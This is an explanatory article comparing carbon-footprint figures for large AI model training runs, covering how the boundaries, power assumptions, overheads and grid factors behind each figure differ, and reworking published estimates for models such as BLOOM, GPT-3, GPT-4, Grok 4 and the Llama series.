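# Comparing the carbon footprints of large model training runs

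## What a figure for training emissions counts

Training a large AI model keeps hundreds or thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, usually on electricity that comes in part from fossil fuels. The carbon footprint of training is the greenhouse gas that this work releases. Some studies also include the gas released in making the chips. Researchers express the total in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (tCO2eq), a unit that weights each gas by its warming effect. A tonne of methane, for example, counts as about 25 tonnes of CO2. Published footprints range from tens of tonnes to many thousands.

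A single model can have several footprints, depending on the boundary, the line between what a figure counts and what it leaves out. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) gives three figures for BLOOM, which an international research project trained on a public supercomputer in France. The chips' electricity during the final run accounts for about 25 tonnes. Adding idle power and hardware manufacture brings the total to about 50 tonnes, and adding the project's other experiments brings it to about 124.

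### The stages of building a model

Developers now build a language model in several stages. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, describe them for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI:

- Data generation: existing models write or filter training text for the new one. In Olmo 3 this text served the later stages, from fine-tuning onwards.
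- Pretraining: the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, about 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for Olmo 3.
- Mid-training: the same kind of learning continues on a smaller, carefully chosen collection, here 100 billion tokens at a time.
- Long-context extension: a further 50 billion tokens teach the model to handle long inputs.
- Supervised fine-tuning: the model learns to imitate example answers.
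- Preference optimisation: the model learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other.
- Reinforcement learning: the model writes many answers of its own, an automatic check scores them, and training reinforces whatever scored well.

Fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning together make up post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model.

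The final training run is the run, or set of runs, that produced the released model. Development comes before it and includes failed runs, searches for good settings, trials of different data mixtures, and ablations, in which researchers remove one ingredient to see what it contributed. Every training stage needs its own development work. Morrison and colleagues count one major development cycle in a pretraining-only pipeline and at least six in their own. A study of the full pipeline covers data generation, development and all the training stages, but most developers' figures cover much less.

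### The formula

Nearly every study in this field uses some version of the same calculation:

emissions = (GPU-hours × power per GPU × overhead × carbon intensity) + embodied emissions

The part in brackets gives the operational emissions, those from the electricity used.

A GPU-hour is one graphics processor (GPU) in use for one hour. It measures time rather than work, so GPU-hours on different chips can't simply be added together. Morrison and colleagues generated data on AMD processors that drew about 200 watts per logical GPU, compared with about 600 for the Nvidia H100 chips they used for training. They list the two kinds of hours separately.

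The figure for power per GPU can come from a meter or a data sheet. The data sheet gives the rated power, or thermal design power (TDP), which is the maximum power the manufacturer designed the chip to sustain. Many studies use TDP because nobody logged the actual draw, which it tends to overstate. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) reports that H100 servers drew on average no more than 76% of their rated power even under heavy training loads, and that estimates from rated power were off by 27–37%.

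A chip's rated power is a reasonable estimate of the power it draws in pretraining, but a poor one for much of the training that follows. Olmo 3 was trained on H100s, which are rated at 700 watts. The chips drew 620–649 watts in pretraining and 272–361 watts in preference optimisation. In reinforcement learning, the chips that updated the model drew only 130–220 watts, because they spent about three quarters of the time waiting for other chips to finish generating answers.

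Overhead covers everything in the building that isn't a GPU. The usual measure is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, every kilowatt-hour of computing requires another 0.2 for cooling, lighting and electrical losses. But computing equipment includes the processors, memory and network switches around the GPUs, so multiplying GPU power by PUE alone leaves them out. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimated three factors for a large AI data centre at peak load: 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for other computing equipment and 1.4 for the building. Their product is 2.44, which means the GPUs use about 40% of the power. Morrison and colleagues used Epoch AI's factors for servers and other equipment (1.74 together) and multiplied them by their own data centre's PUE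 of 1.2, for an overhead of about 2.1. Epoch AI worked from the specifications of a newer Nvidia system, so the 1.74 is an approximation for H100s.

Luccioni and colleagues divided the electricity differently, separating dynamic power (the extra power that machines draw while a job runs) from idle power (what they draw when switched on but not working). On BLOOM's cluster, dynamic power made up 54.5% of the total, idle power 32%, and networking, cooling and other infrastructure the remaining 13.5%. Idle draw is hard to generalise. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power, but some of their industry contacts thought that idle draw could reach 50% in commercial use. Rated power already includes a chip's idle draw, so a study that starts from rated power and then adds idle power counts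 some idle power twice.

Carbon intensity is the emissions per kilowatt-hour of electricity on a given grid. It was about 57 grams for BLOOM in France and 332 for Olmo 3 in Texas.

Embodied emissions come from making the hardware. Studies spread them over the hardware's working life and assign the training run a share based on the hours it used. Morrison and colleagues assume a four-year life and estimate 0.013 kg per GPU-hour. This is the least reliable number in the calculation because GPU manufacturers don't publish the data behind it.

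### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 chips run for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, for a total of 1 million GPU-hours. The chips are rated at 700 watts but draw 500 on average, so they use 500 megawatt-hours (MWh). An overhead factor of 2 doubles this to 1,000 MWh. On a grid that emits 0.4 kg of CO2eq per kilowatt-hour, the electricity causes 400 tonnes of emissions. Embodied emissions of 0.01 kg per GPU-hour add 10 tonnes, which brings the total to 410 tCO2eq.

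Each row below changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Energy (MWh) | Emissions (tCO2eq) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 410 |
| Rated power (700 W) for measured power | 1,400 | 570 |
| PUE of 1.2 as the only overhead | 600 | 250 |
| No embodied emissions | 1,000 | 400 |
| Clean grid (0.05 kg/kWh) | 1,000 | 60 |
| Coal-heavy grid (0.8 kg/kWh) | 1,000 | 810 |
| Whole project, at five times the GPU-hours | 5,000 | 2,050 |

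The grid and the size of the project affect the total most. A factor of five for the project is realistic, since Morrison and colleagues found that counting only the final runs of Olmo 3 would understate its impact roughly fivefold. Embodied emissions are 10 tonnes in both cases, which is 2% of the initial total but a sixth of the total on the clean grid.

Using rated power and counting only PUE as overhead shift the result in opposite directions, so a study that does both can get close to the true figure by luck. It gets 346 tonnes, which is closer to 410 than either shortcut gets alone. Many published figures use both shortcuts. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its first LLaMA models, multiplies GPU-hours by power per GPU and by PUE. According to Morrison and colleagues, Meta's reports assume that the chips ran at full power throughout.

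Only some of these changes affect how much carbon the run emits. Moving the run to a coal-heavy grid increases emissions, but using the data sheet instead of a meter changes only the reported figure.

### Four boundary questions

In *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint* (July 2026), Bashir, Grimaldi and their colleagues at Amazon sort these choices into four questions: which activities a figure covers, which power draws it counts, whether it includes hardware manufacturing, and which grid factor it uses to convert energy to carbon. They mainly want to divide training emissions among the requests that a finished model later answers, but they found no agreed total to divide. They also propose tiers of reporting, starting with what developers can already disclose.

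They argue for a wide boundary on which activities to count. ISO 14044, the international standard for life-cycle assessment, lets a study leave out a process only if its contribution is negligible, typically below 1% of energy or mass. Research and development is far above that. By their count, a whole project takes two to three times the GPU-hours of its final run when the design is familiar, and up to 25 times when it is new. A wide boundary also has problems, though. Developers keep fine-tuning many models after release, so it isn't obvious when training ends. Many companies also build on the same base model. If each of them reported all the emissions from training Llama 3, those emissions would be counted thousands of times, but if none did, they would not be counted at all.

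Bashir and colleagues regard figures that count only the GPUs' dynamic energy, with or without PUE, as lower bounds. This is right when a study measured power, but it may not hold when the study used rated power, because the starting figure is then already too high.

Whether to count emissions from making the hardware depends on how the figure will be used. A public account of a model's emissions should include them, but someone deciding where to run a job should ignore them, because the chips already exist and the emissions from making them are the same wherever the job runs.

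Among the models compared, the choice of grid factor alone changed reported training emissions by up to 7.5 times, from 57 grams per kilowatt-hour for BLOOM to 429 for OpenAI's GPT-3. Wrong assumptions about location can cause similarly large errors. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025), which estimates footprints from public information, put BLOOM at 220 tonnes, compared with a published range of 50–80, because of its assumptions about the training location and electricity source. An analyst who knows the location must still choose between the grid's average carbon intensity and its marginal intensity, which is that of the power stations that respond to extra demand. Bashir and colleagues leave that choice to a future common standard.

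### Location-based and market-based counting

Clean energy purchases also complicate the count. The GHG Protocol publishes the most widely used rules for corporate emissions, and its *Scope 2 Guidance Executive Summary* sets out two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. The location-based method uses the average emissions intensity of the grid where the company consumes the power. The market-based method uses the emission rates in the company's contracts, such as an agreement with a wind farm or a certificate that carries the claim to a unit of renewable generation. For electricity without a contract, it uses the average rate of the energy that nobody has claimed, known as the residual mix.

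In the worked example, a developer with wind certificates for all 1,000 MWh would report 400 tonnes of electricity emissions under the location-based method and zero under the market-based method. The GHG Protocol requires companies to report both numbers wherever contracts such as these certificates are available. A certificate supplies an emission rate for electricity the company used, unlike a carbon offset, which is a claim to have avoided emissions somewhere else.

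The location-based figure is more informative for comparing training runs, because a market-based figure can fall to zero through purchasing alone, with no change in the computing or the local grid. The current rules ask for certificates from the same market and from as close as possible to the time of use, so solar power generated at noon can still cover electricity that a data centre uses at night. *Proposed changes to the GHG Protocol scope 2 guidance*, by Redburn, Burpee and Maynard, explains the GHG Protocol's October 2025 proposal that contracts match consumption hour by hour. The proposal met resistance, and Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reported plans for a second consultation later in 2026 and a new standard in 2027.

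### Energy and carbon as separate readings

A low carbon figure may reflect an efficient training run or just a low-carbon grid. Luccioni and colleagues compared BLOOM with OPT, a Meta model of almost the same size. BLOOM emitted 25 tonnes and OPT 70, even though BLOOM used more electricity (433 MWh against 324). *LLaMA* removes the effect of the grid by applying the US average of 0.385 kg per kilowatt-hour to every model it compares. At that rate, BLOOM's electricity produces more emissions than OPT's, 167 tonnes against 125.

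The 25 and 70 tonnes are the better guide to what the training emitted, and the energy figures are the better guide to how much electricity it used. Bashir and colleagues want developers to publish both, which no current standard requires. An energy figure also depends on which equipment it counts. BLOOM's 433 MWh is the rated power of its GPUs multiplied by their hours of use, and it excludes the rest of the servers and the cooling.

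## Estimates made from outside

Many developers don't publish the energy use or carbon emissions of their training runs, so outsiders have to estimate both. They start from public information, such as the number of chips or the size of the model, and make assumptions about the rest. The figures in circulation for closed models such as GPT-4 and Grok 4 are estimates of this kind.

### The architecture search

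*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) contains the best-known early estimate. A neural architecture search at Google was estimated to have emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO2eq, about what five cars emit over their lifetimes. In such a search, a program tries thousands of variants of a network to find a better one. The network in this case was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

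Strubell and colleagues had no access to Google's records, so they took hardware and training times from published papers and measured power by running models themselves for up to a day. Google's paper reported that the search took 979 million training steps. An earlier paper reported that the larger standard Transformer took 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. At that speed, the search would have taken about 274,000 hours. The eight GPUs and their server drew about 1.5 kilowatts, so the total energy, after multiplying by a PUE of 1.58, was 656 MWh. At the average carbon intensity of the US grid, using that much energy would emit 284 tonnes.

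The corrected figure is 3.2 tonnes. It comes from Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, a team from Google and Berkeley that included everyone who had run the search. Their corrections, applied one after another, look like this:

| Correction | Reduction | Running total (tCO2eq) |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | | 284 |
| Small test model instead of the full-size one | 18.7 times | 15.2 |
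| Google's TPU v2 chips instead of P100s | 3.3 times | 4.6 |
| PUE of 1.10 instead of 1.58 | 1.4 times | 3.2 |
| Georgia's grid instead of the US average | almost none | 3.2 |

The first correction removes 269 of the 281 tonnes. Google's researchers had tested the candidates on a smaller Transformer, which needed 2.3 times less computing per step, and with an eighth as much text in each step. Strubell and colleagues assumed that every step ran at full size. Patterson and colleagues agreed that the necessary details were scattered over several parts of Google's paper. The 2019 paper already listed a nearly correct duration for the same search, 32,623 hours on a single TPU, Google's own AI chip. The recalculation used 32,633. Strubell and colleagues left the carbon column for the TPU blank because they had no public figure for its power draw.

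The hardware and data centre corrections reflect a change of scenario rather than a mistake, because the 2019 estimate was for ordinary GPUs in an average US data centre. The 88-fold gap therefore combines that change with an 18.7-fold mistake. The original power figure was too low. Strubell and colleagues put it at 189 watts per P100, while Patterson and colleagues measured 296 watts on the larger Transformer, counting everything in the rack. For a single ordinary training run of that model, the 2019 estimate was 87 kg and the 2021 figure was 136 kg.

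Newspapers made the number more misleading by reporting it as the emissions from training one model. It was for an architecture search, which developers don't repeat for every model they train. Google reused the result of this search in a chatbot called Meena and estimates that doing so saved 48.5 tonnes, fifteen times what the search had emitted.

Strubell and colleagues could estimate emissions more reliably for one of their own projects because they had its logs. The project's 4,789 training jobs emitted about 36 tonnes over 172 days, while training the model once emitted 18 kg.

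### GPT-3

Patterson and colleagues also produced the standard figure for GPT-3, the model OpenAI released in 2020. It is only partly an outside estimate, since OpenAI supplied several of the inputs. The calculation has four steps:

1. OpenAI had published the total computation, 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. It told the team that each V100 GPU performed 24.6 trillion operations per second, which makes about 3.5 million GPU-hours.
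2. OpenAI had measured 330 watts per GPU, including a share of the server. That gives 1,170 MWh.
3. The data centre's PUE was 1.10, which raises the energy to 1,287 MWh.
4. The US average of 0.429 kg per kilowatt-hour converts this to 552 tonnes.

The paper also states that 10,000 GPUs ran for 14.8 days. The number of GPUs is a guess from an Nvidia press release, but it doesn't affect the result, because half as many GPUs would have run for twice as long.

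The carbon intensity of the grid is the least certain input. Patterson and colleagues knew it for the sites where Google had trained its own large models, where it ranged from 0.201 to 0.545 kg per kilowatt-hour. For GPT-3, which ran in a Microsoft data centre, they used the national average. The same energy use would produce 259 tonnes at the low end of Google's range and 701 tonnes at the high end.

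A figure of 502 tonnes also circulates. It covers the computing equipment without the data centre's overhead, and is 552 tonnes divided by the PUE of 1.1. The corresponding energy use is 1,170 MWh, but the comparison table in the BLOOM paper by Luccioni and colleagues lists 502 tonnes beside 1,287 MWh, which includes the overhead. Dividing 502 tonnes by 1,287 MWh gives a carbon intensity of 0.39 tonnes per MWh instead of 0.429. Multiplying the 1,287 MWh by the PUE again counts the overhead twice and leads to an estimate of about 607 tonnes.

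### From parameters to carbon

OpenAI gave Patterson and colleagues the chips' speed and power. For most closed models, outsiders have neither figure and must estimate both. *LLMCarbon* (Faiz, Kaneda and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early tool for doing this from a description of the model, the hardware and the data centre. (Its introduction repeats the five-car comparison, which had been corrected two years earlier.) Later estimates follow much the same steps.

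**Operations.** Training a model with *P* parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) on *D* tokens takes about 6 × *P* × *D* operations. Two of the six come from running the model forward on a token, and the other four from calculating how to adjust each parameter. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so its 3.14 × 10²³ operations correspond to about 300 billion tokens. Counting every parameter would overstate the operations for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of the network for each token. Google's Switch Transformer has 1,500 billion parameters, over eight times as many as GPT-3, but its training used 179 MWh, about a seventh of the energy used to train GPT-3. For such models, Faiz and colleagues set *P* to the parameter count of the smaller dense model on which the design builds.

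An outside estimator calculates chip-hours by dividing the number of operations in the training run by the chip's speed. The data sheet lists a peak speed, but no training run sustains it, because chips wait for data and for each other. The estimator has to multiply the peak by the fraction the run is expected to reach, which is often the hardest number to guess. According to Faiz and colleagues, a well-arranged cluster of 1,500 V100s could train GPT-3 at 47% of peak speed. The actual run reached 19.7%, so it needed 2.4 times as many GPU-hours.

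**Energy.** Energy is chip-hours multiplied by power, with the overheads for servers and the building included. *LLMCarbon* multiplies each device's peak power by its "hardware efficiency". If this is the same efficiency as in the previous step, the two cancel out, and a run that uses its chips inefficiently appears to need no more energy than one that uses them well. In GPT-3's training, power did not fall in proportion to speed. The chips ran at a fifth of their peak speed, yet each drew 330 watts including its share of the server, more than the chip's own rating of 300 watts.

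The estimator calculates carbon emissions by multiplying the energy used by the grid's carbon intensity, and may add a share of the emissions from making the hardware. Faiz and colleagues calculate manufacturing emissions from the chip's area, using 1.8 kg of CO2 per square centimetre for an H100.

Faiz and colleagues report that their tool's estimates differ from Google's published footprints by at most 8.2%. But the tool takes the hardware and data centre as inputs, and an outsider has to guess both for closed models, so this agreement is weak evidence of its accuracy for them.

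### A decade of models at once

*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* applies the method on a much larger scale. Of the 897 entries in Epoch AI's database of notable models, the researchers found enough information to estimate 234. For 131 of these, the database listed the length of the run and the number of chips, which they multiplied to get GPU-hours. For the other 103, they divided the number of operations by the chip's peak speed and by an efficiency of 27%.

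The 27% efficiency estimate comes from a line fitted to 100 models. GPU-hours could be calculated both ways for 119 models, but 19 were excluded because their implied efficiency was below 10% or above 100%. The fit has an R² of 0.98, but the models span several orders of magnitude, so an error of a factor of two barely shows. For GPT-3, an efficiency of 27% would give 2.6 million GPU-hours instead of 3.5 million.

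The other inputs are also general assumptions: all chips run at their full rated power, PUE falls from 1.75 in 2010 to 1.2 in 2018 and stays there, and the electricity has the average mix of the developer's home country. Hardware is assumed to last three years and be busy half the time, which determines each run's share of manufacturing emissions.

The researchers also tested efficiencies of 20% and 35%. The average footprint rose by 10% at 20% efficiency and fell by 17% at 35%. These changes are small partly because the averages include the 56% of models whose hours were known and so didn't change. For a model with estimated hours, an efficiency of 20% would raise the footprint by 35%, and an efficiency of 35% would lower it by 23%.

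The researchers also compared their estimates with published figures and report that most were close. One of the largest errors was for BLOOM, which they estimated at 220 tonnes, compared with a published 50 to 80. Choosing the electricity grid by the developer's home country can easily give the wrong grid for an international project.

The estimate for GPT-4 is about 15,000 tonnes, of which 12,200 come from electricity and the rest from hardware manufacture. The reference figure, 12,000 to 15,000 tonnes, covers only electricity, so the 12,200 is the part to compare with it. The agreement is much closer than for BLOOM, but the reference comes from a blog post and is also an estimate. Two estimates based on the same public clues can agree even if the clues are wrong. BLOOM's training location and energy are known, so the error there is better evidence of the method's accuracy for a single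 model.

### GPT-4 and Grok 4

The largest outside estimate here is Epoch AI's figure of about 154,000 tonnes for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field that draws on Epoch AI's data, gives a second set of figures. The table lists the inputs behind three estimates, with the survey's totals in the last row.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
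|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate by | Patterson and colleagues | *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* | Epoch AI |
| GPU-hours | 3.5 million (V100) | 57 million (A100) | 246 million (H100) |
| Power per GPU, with its share of other equipment | 330 W, measured | about 480 W, from rated power | about 1,070 W, from 75% of rated power |
| PUE | 1.10 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Carbon intensity (kg/kWh) | 0.429 (US average) | about 0.37 (US average) | 0.49 (natural gas) |
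| Hardware manufacture | left out | 3,300 t | left out |
| Energy (GWh) | 1.3 | 32.8 | 310 |
| Emissions (tCO2eq) | 552 | about 15,000 | 154,000 |
| Stanford HAI's total (tCO2eq) | 588 | 5,184 | 72,816 |

Epoch AI estimated the 246 million GPU-hours from what was known about Grok 3's training and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled it up. It warns that xAI's public statements are often vague and that the number is very uncertain. Training time and chip count affect the emissions estimate only through their product, GPU-hours. The assumed power source is better supported, since xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis appears to have run mainly on mobile gas turbines at the time. At the carbon intensity used for GPT-4, emissions from the same energy would be about 115,000 tonnes.

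Stanford HAI's figure for Grok 4 is less than half of Epoch AI's. Different assumptions about overheads and the grid would be enough to explain the gap. Multiplying the 246 million GPU-hours by the chip's rated 700 watts and by 0.423 kg per kilowatt-hour, an older US average, gives about 72,800 tonnes, with nothing added for servers or cooling. This matches Stanford HAI's figure, though the match may be a coincidence. The same calculation gives about 9,600 tonnes for GPT-4, nearly twice the survey's figure, so that figure was probably based on a different GPU-hour count as well.

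Estimates can also give the same total but cover different emissions. In the modelling study, the 15,000 tonnes for GPT-4 cover one successful run and its share of the hardware. Masley's blog post *Training AI models doesn't emit that much* also uses 15,000 tonnes, but as a deliberately high figure that is partly meant to cover failed runs.

The footprints of newer closed models are harder to estimate. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their most resource-intensive systems. When Epoch AI can't count a model's training operations or work from the hardware, it can infer the computation from the model's benchmark scores. A carbon estimate based on that figure includes uncertainty about the computation as well as the power use and the grid's carbon intensity.

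### Which errors cancel

Some errors are as likely to make an estimate too high as too low, and these shrink when an analyst looks at many models together. One example is the error from not knowing which grid supplied the power. Patterson and colleagues knew where Google had trained four of its large models, so the table can compare those models' emissions on the actual grids with what an outsider would estimate from the US average.

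| Model | Actual grid (tCO2eq) | US average (tCO2eq) |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 46.7 | 36.8 |
| Meena | 96.4 | 99.5 |
| GShard-600B | 4.8 | 10.3 |
| Switch Transformer | 72.2 | 76.8 |
| Total | 220.1 | 223.4 |

The estimated total for the four models is off by less than 2%, which is partly luck with so few models. But the estimate for GShard is more than twice the true figure, and the one for T5 is a fifth too low because Google trained it in Taiwan, on a dirtier grid. Similarly, a chip efficiency of 27% may be a fair average but badly wrong for a particular run.

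Some errors push every estimate in the same direction, so averaging can't remove them. Rated power usually overstates what chips draw, and leaving out development understates the footprint of every project. Patterson and colleagues found both errors that mostly average out and errors that don't when they compared two online calculators with their own figures. One calculator gave between 0.53 and 1.64 times their result for individual models, but averaged 0.92. The other ranged from 0.91 to 2.42 and averaged 1.48, so its users would overestimate even when averaging over many models.

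A constant bias does less harm to a trend than to individual estimates. If every footprint is 30% too high, the growth rate is unchanged. The modelling study's main conclusion, that training footprints grew exponentially between 2013 and 2025, is therefore more secure than any of its individual numbers. The trend still rose when the researchers simulated a grid that became 25% cleaner every year from 2019, which cuts a 2025 model's electricity emissions by more than a factor of five but leaves the emissions from making its hardware unchanged. A bias that changes over time would distort the trend more. Reinforcement learning now makes up more of some models' training, and chips can draw far less than their rated power during it, so estimates based on rated power may exaggerate recent growth. Growth in uncounted development work would have the opposite effect.

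Adding up the emissions of many models is more prone to error than looking at the trend, because a few very large runs dominate the total. Stanford HAI lists 13 models, and Grok 3 and Grok 4 account for 87% of their combined emissions. Replacing Stanford HAI's figure for Grok 4 with Epoch AI's would add about 81,000 tonnes to the total, four times the combined emissions of the other 11 models.

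## Developers' figures for the final training run

Developers know how long their chips ran, which outsiders usually have to estimate. Those who publish a carbon figure mostly apply the usual formula to the released model alone, using the chips' rated power instead of measured power. They report the result in a short paragraph and a table, either in a technical report or on the model card (the model's documentation page). *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) calls this method a kind of reverse engineering that compensates for missing power data, and advises comparing the results with care because no standard method exists.

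### The Llama series

Meta has published figures of this kind for its Llama models since 2023.

| Release | GPU-hours | Power per GPU | kg CO2eq per kWh of chip energy | Location-based total (tCO2eq) | Market-based total (tCO2eq) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 (2023) | 1.77 million (A100) | 400 W | 0.424 | 300 | not given |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 3.31 million (A100) | 350 or 400 W | 0.424 | 539 | not given |
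| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 39.3 million (H100) | 700 W | 0.414 | 11,390 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 (2024) | 0.83 million (H100) | 700 W | 0.413 | 240 | 0 |
| Llama 4 (2025) | 7.38 million (H100) | 700 W | 0.387 | 1,999 | 0 |

The fourth column is the reported total divided by the chips' energy (GPU-hours times power), so it combines PUE and carbon intensity. Meta stated them separately only for Llama 1, where it used a PUE of 1.1 and the US average carbon intensity of 0.385 kg per kilowatt-hour.

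*Llama 2* (2023) gives no carbon intensity, but Llama 1's values reproduce its published emissions to within about a hundredth of a tonne for every model. For the 7B model, 184,320 GPU hours × 0.4 kW × 1.1 × 0.385 kg/kWh comes to 31.2 tonnes, the published figure. The paper's text says the calculation leaves out data centre cooling, but the table's caption describes the power as adjusted for "power usage efficiency". The arithmetic supports the caption, because it matches only when the 1.1 multiplier for that adjustment is included.

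*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta kept the full-power assumption for Llama 3 but switched to a regional carbon intensity. The switch made little difference, since the combined factor for Llama 3.1 is only 2% below Llama 1's. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card doesn't state the region, the intensity or the PUE. It links to a methodology, but the user mrchrisadams (2024) wrote in *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint* that the link led to a paper that appeared to be about Google. Another user pointed him to the Llama 2 paper instead.

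Total reported emissions grew 38-fold between Llama 1 and Llama 3.1. GPU-hours rose 22-fold and the rated power of the chips rose 1.75-fold. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, accounts for 8,930 tonnes of the Llama 3.1 total of 11,390 tonnes.

Llama 4's total of 1,999 tonnes is much lower than Llama 3.1's, mostly because it doesn't include a very large model. NVIDIA's *llama 4 scout 17b 16e instruct* page, which carries a copy of Meta's card, lists 1,354 tonnes for Scout and 645 for Maverick. The card has no row for Behemoth, a much larger model that Meta described as a teacher for the new models and that was still training when Scout and Maverick came out. Without its 405B model, Llama 3.1 would come to 2,460 tonnes.

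Meta reports market-based emissions of zero for the 8B model, against a location-based figure of 420 tonnes, and for the 405B model, against 8,930 tonnes. The zeros are based on Meta's claim that it has matched all its electricity use with renewable energy since 2020. For Llama 2, Meta instead claimed that its sustainability programme had directly offset all 539 tonnes.

Meta once estimated the footprint of the work around the final runs. *LLaMA* estimated that developing the first models occupied 2,048 A100s for about five months, used 2,638 MWh and emitted 1,015 tonnes, more than three times the 300 tonnes from the final runs. At the paper's own power and PUE, 2,638 MWh would run those chips for only four months, so the true figure may be higher. A year earlier, *No Language Left Behind* (2022), from Meta's translation project, had attempted a fuller count that included every step that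 used GPUs. It observed that most earlier papers had reported their largest model's footprint and multiplied it by a factor, usually two.

### OPT and BLOOM on a common grid

Before Llama, Meta released OPT, a model the size of GPT-3. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, put its training emissions at 75 tonnes, about a seventh of GPT-3's, and credited their software and a newer generation of Nvidia chips. OPT's figure corresponds to 324 MWh at 0.231 kg per kilowatt-hour, while the standard GPT-3 estimate is 1,287 MWh at 0.429 kg. Lower energy use therefore accounts for a factor of four, and a cleaner grid for almost another factor of two. The factor of four overstates OPT's energy savings, because the GPT-3 figure includes the servers and the building, while OPT's covers only the chips.

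*LLaMA* recalculates the emissions of OPT and BLOOM using the US average carbon intensity of electricity and the same 400 watts per GPU and PUE of 1.1 that it uses for the LLaMA models.

| | OPT | BLOOM | Llama 1 65B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours (A100) | 809,472 | 1,082,880 | 1,022,362 |
| Energy (MWh) | 356 | 475 | 449 |
| Emissions at the US average (tCO2eq) | 137 | 183 | 173 |
| Carbon intensity of the model's own grid (kg/kWh) | 0.231 | 0.057 | not given |
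| Emissions on that grid (tCO2eq) | 82 | 27 | not given |

All three models ran on the same type of chip and the other inputs are identical, so emissions at the US average equal GPU-hours multiplied by 0.169 kg. The models therefore rank in the same order by emissions as by computing time.

The recalculation raises BLOOM's figure almost sevenfold, from 27 to 183 tonnes, which obscures how much carbon the model avoided by running in France. The Llama 1 paper doesn't say where its models were trained, so a local figure can't be calculated. The 65B model would have emitted about 104 tonnes on OPT's grid and 26 tonnes on BLOOM's.

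*OLMo* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, instead based its figures on the grid at each site. It counts emissions from one of its two 7B training runs as zero because that run took place on a Finnish supercomputer powered by renewable energy. The other run accounts for all of the reported 70 tonnes.

OPT's footprint appears in the literature as 70, 75, 82 and 137 tonnes. The 82-tonne figure applies a PUE of 1.1 to the 75, and the 137-tonne figure also uses a different carbon intensity for the grid. *BLOOM* (2022) gives the 70-tonne figure alongside the same energy use, 324 MWh. None of these figures covers the whole project. Meta's calculation assumes 34 days of training, although Zhang and colleagues describe two months of hardware failures, with at least 35 manual restarts. They estimated that ablations, baselines and downtime would roughly double the total.

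### Rated power against measured power

The full-power assumption moderately overstates the chips' energy use in pretraining. Morrison, Na and colleagues recorded H100s, which are rated at 700 watts, drawing over 600 watts on average while training a 7B model. The draw fell to just over 100 watts whenever the system saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can resume. If the chips draw 600 watts, or slightly more as in Olmo 3's pretraining, using the rating overstates their energy use by 8–17%. The gap is similar for older A100s. *LLM360 K2* (2025), the report on an open 65B model, gives a steady draw of 340 watts per chip, 85% of the 400 watts that Meta assumed.

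Other tools have been less accurate. The calculator mlco2 produced a 69% overestimate, which *Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) attributes to the calculator's assumption that every device works at peak speed and peak power.

Many published totals also omit the rest of the server, so correcting the chip power alone would make them less accurate. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) metered whole servers, including the processors, memory, networking and fans around eight H100s. Their ceiling of 76% of the server's 10.2-kilowatt rating is about 7.8 kilowatts, while the eight chips at their full 700 watts each total only 5.6 kilowatts.

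For the heaviest loads, an estimate based on the server's rated power is about a third too high, and one based on the chips' ratings, which Meta uses, is about 28% too low. If Llama 3.1's servers drew 7.8 kilowatts and Meta's overhead covered only the building, as its PUE did for Llama 1, the location-based total would be about 15,800 tonnes rather than 11,390. That is towards the top of the plausible range, since 76% was a maximum and part of the data came from a single server running benchmarks. The correction would also be smaller if Meta's GPU-hours include much post-training, when chips often draw far less power.

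### Small models with large footprints

Llama 3.1 8B has an eighth of the parameters of Llama 1 65B, but its reported footprint is more than twice as large. Meta increased the number of training tokens by a larger factor than it reduced the number of parameters, so training took more operations.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Operations (10²²) | GPU-hours | tCO2eq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
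| Llama 1 7B | 6.7 | 1 | 4 | 82,000 (A100) | 14 |
| Llama 1 65B | 65.2 | 1.4 | 55 | 1.02 million (A100) | 173 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 15 | 72 | 1.46 million (H100) | 420 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.23 | up to 9 | up to 7 | 370,000 (H100) | 107 |

Developers accept the extra training because a small model costs less to run, so the training can pay for itself over many requests. Within Llama 4, Scout also received more training than the larger Maverick, though both use 17 billion parameters for each token. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives about 40 trillion training tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick, and Scout's emissions are twice as high.

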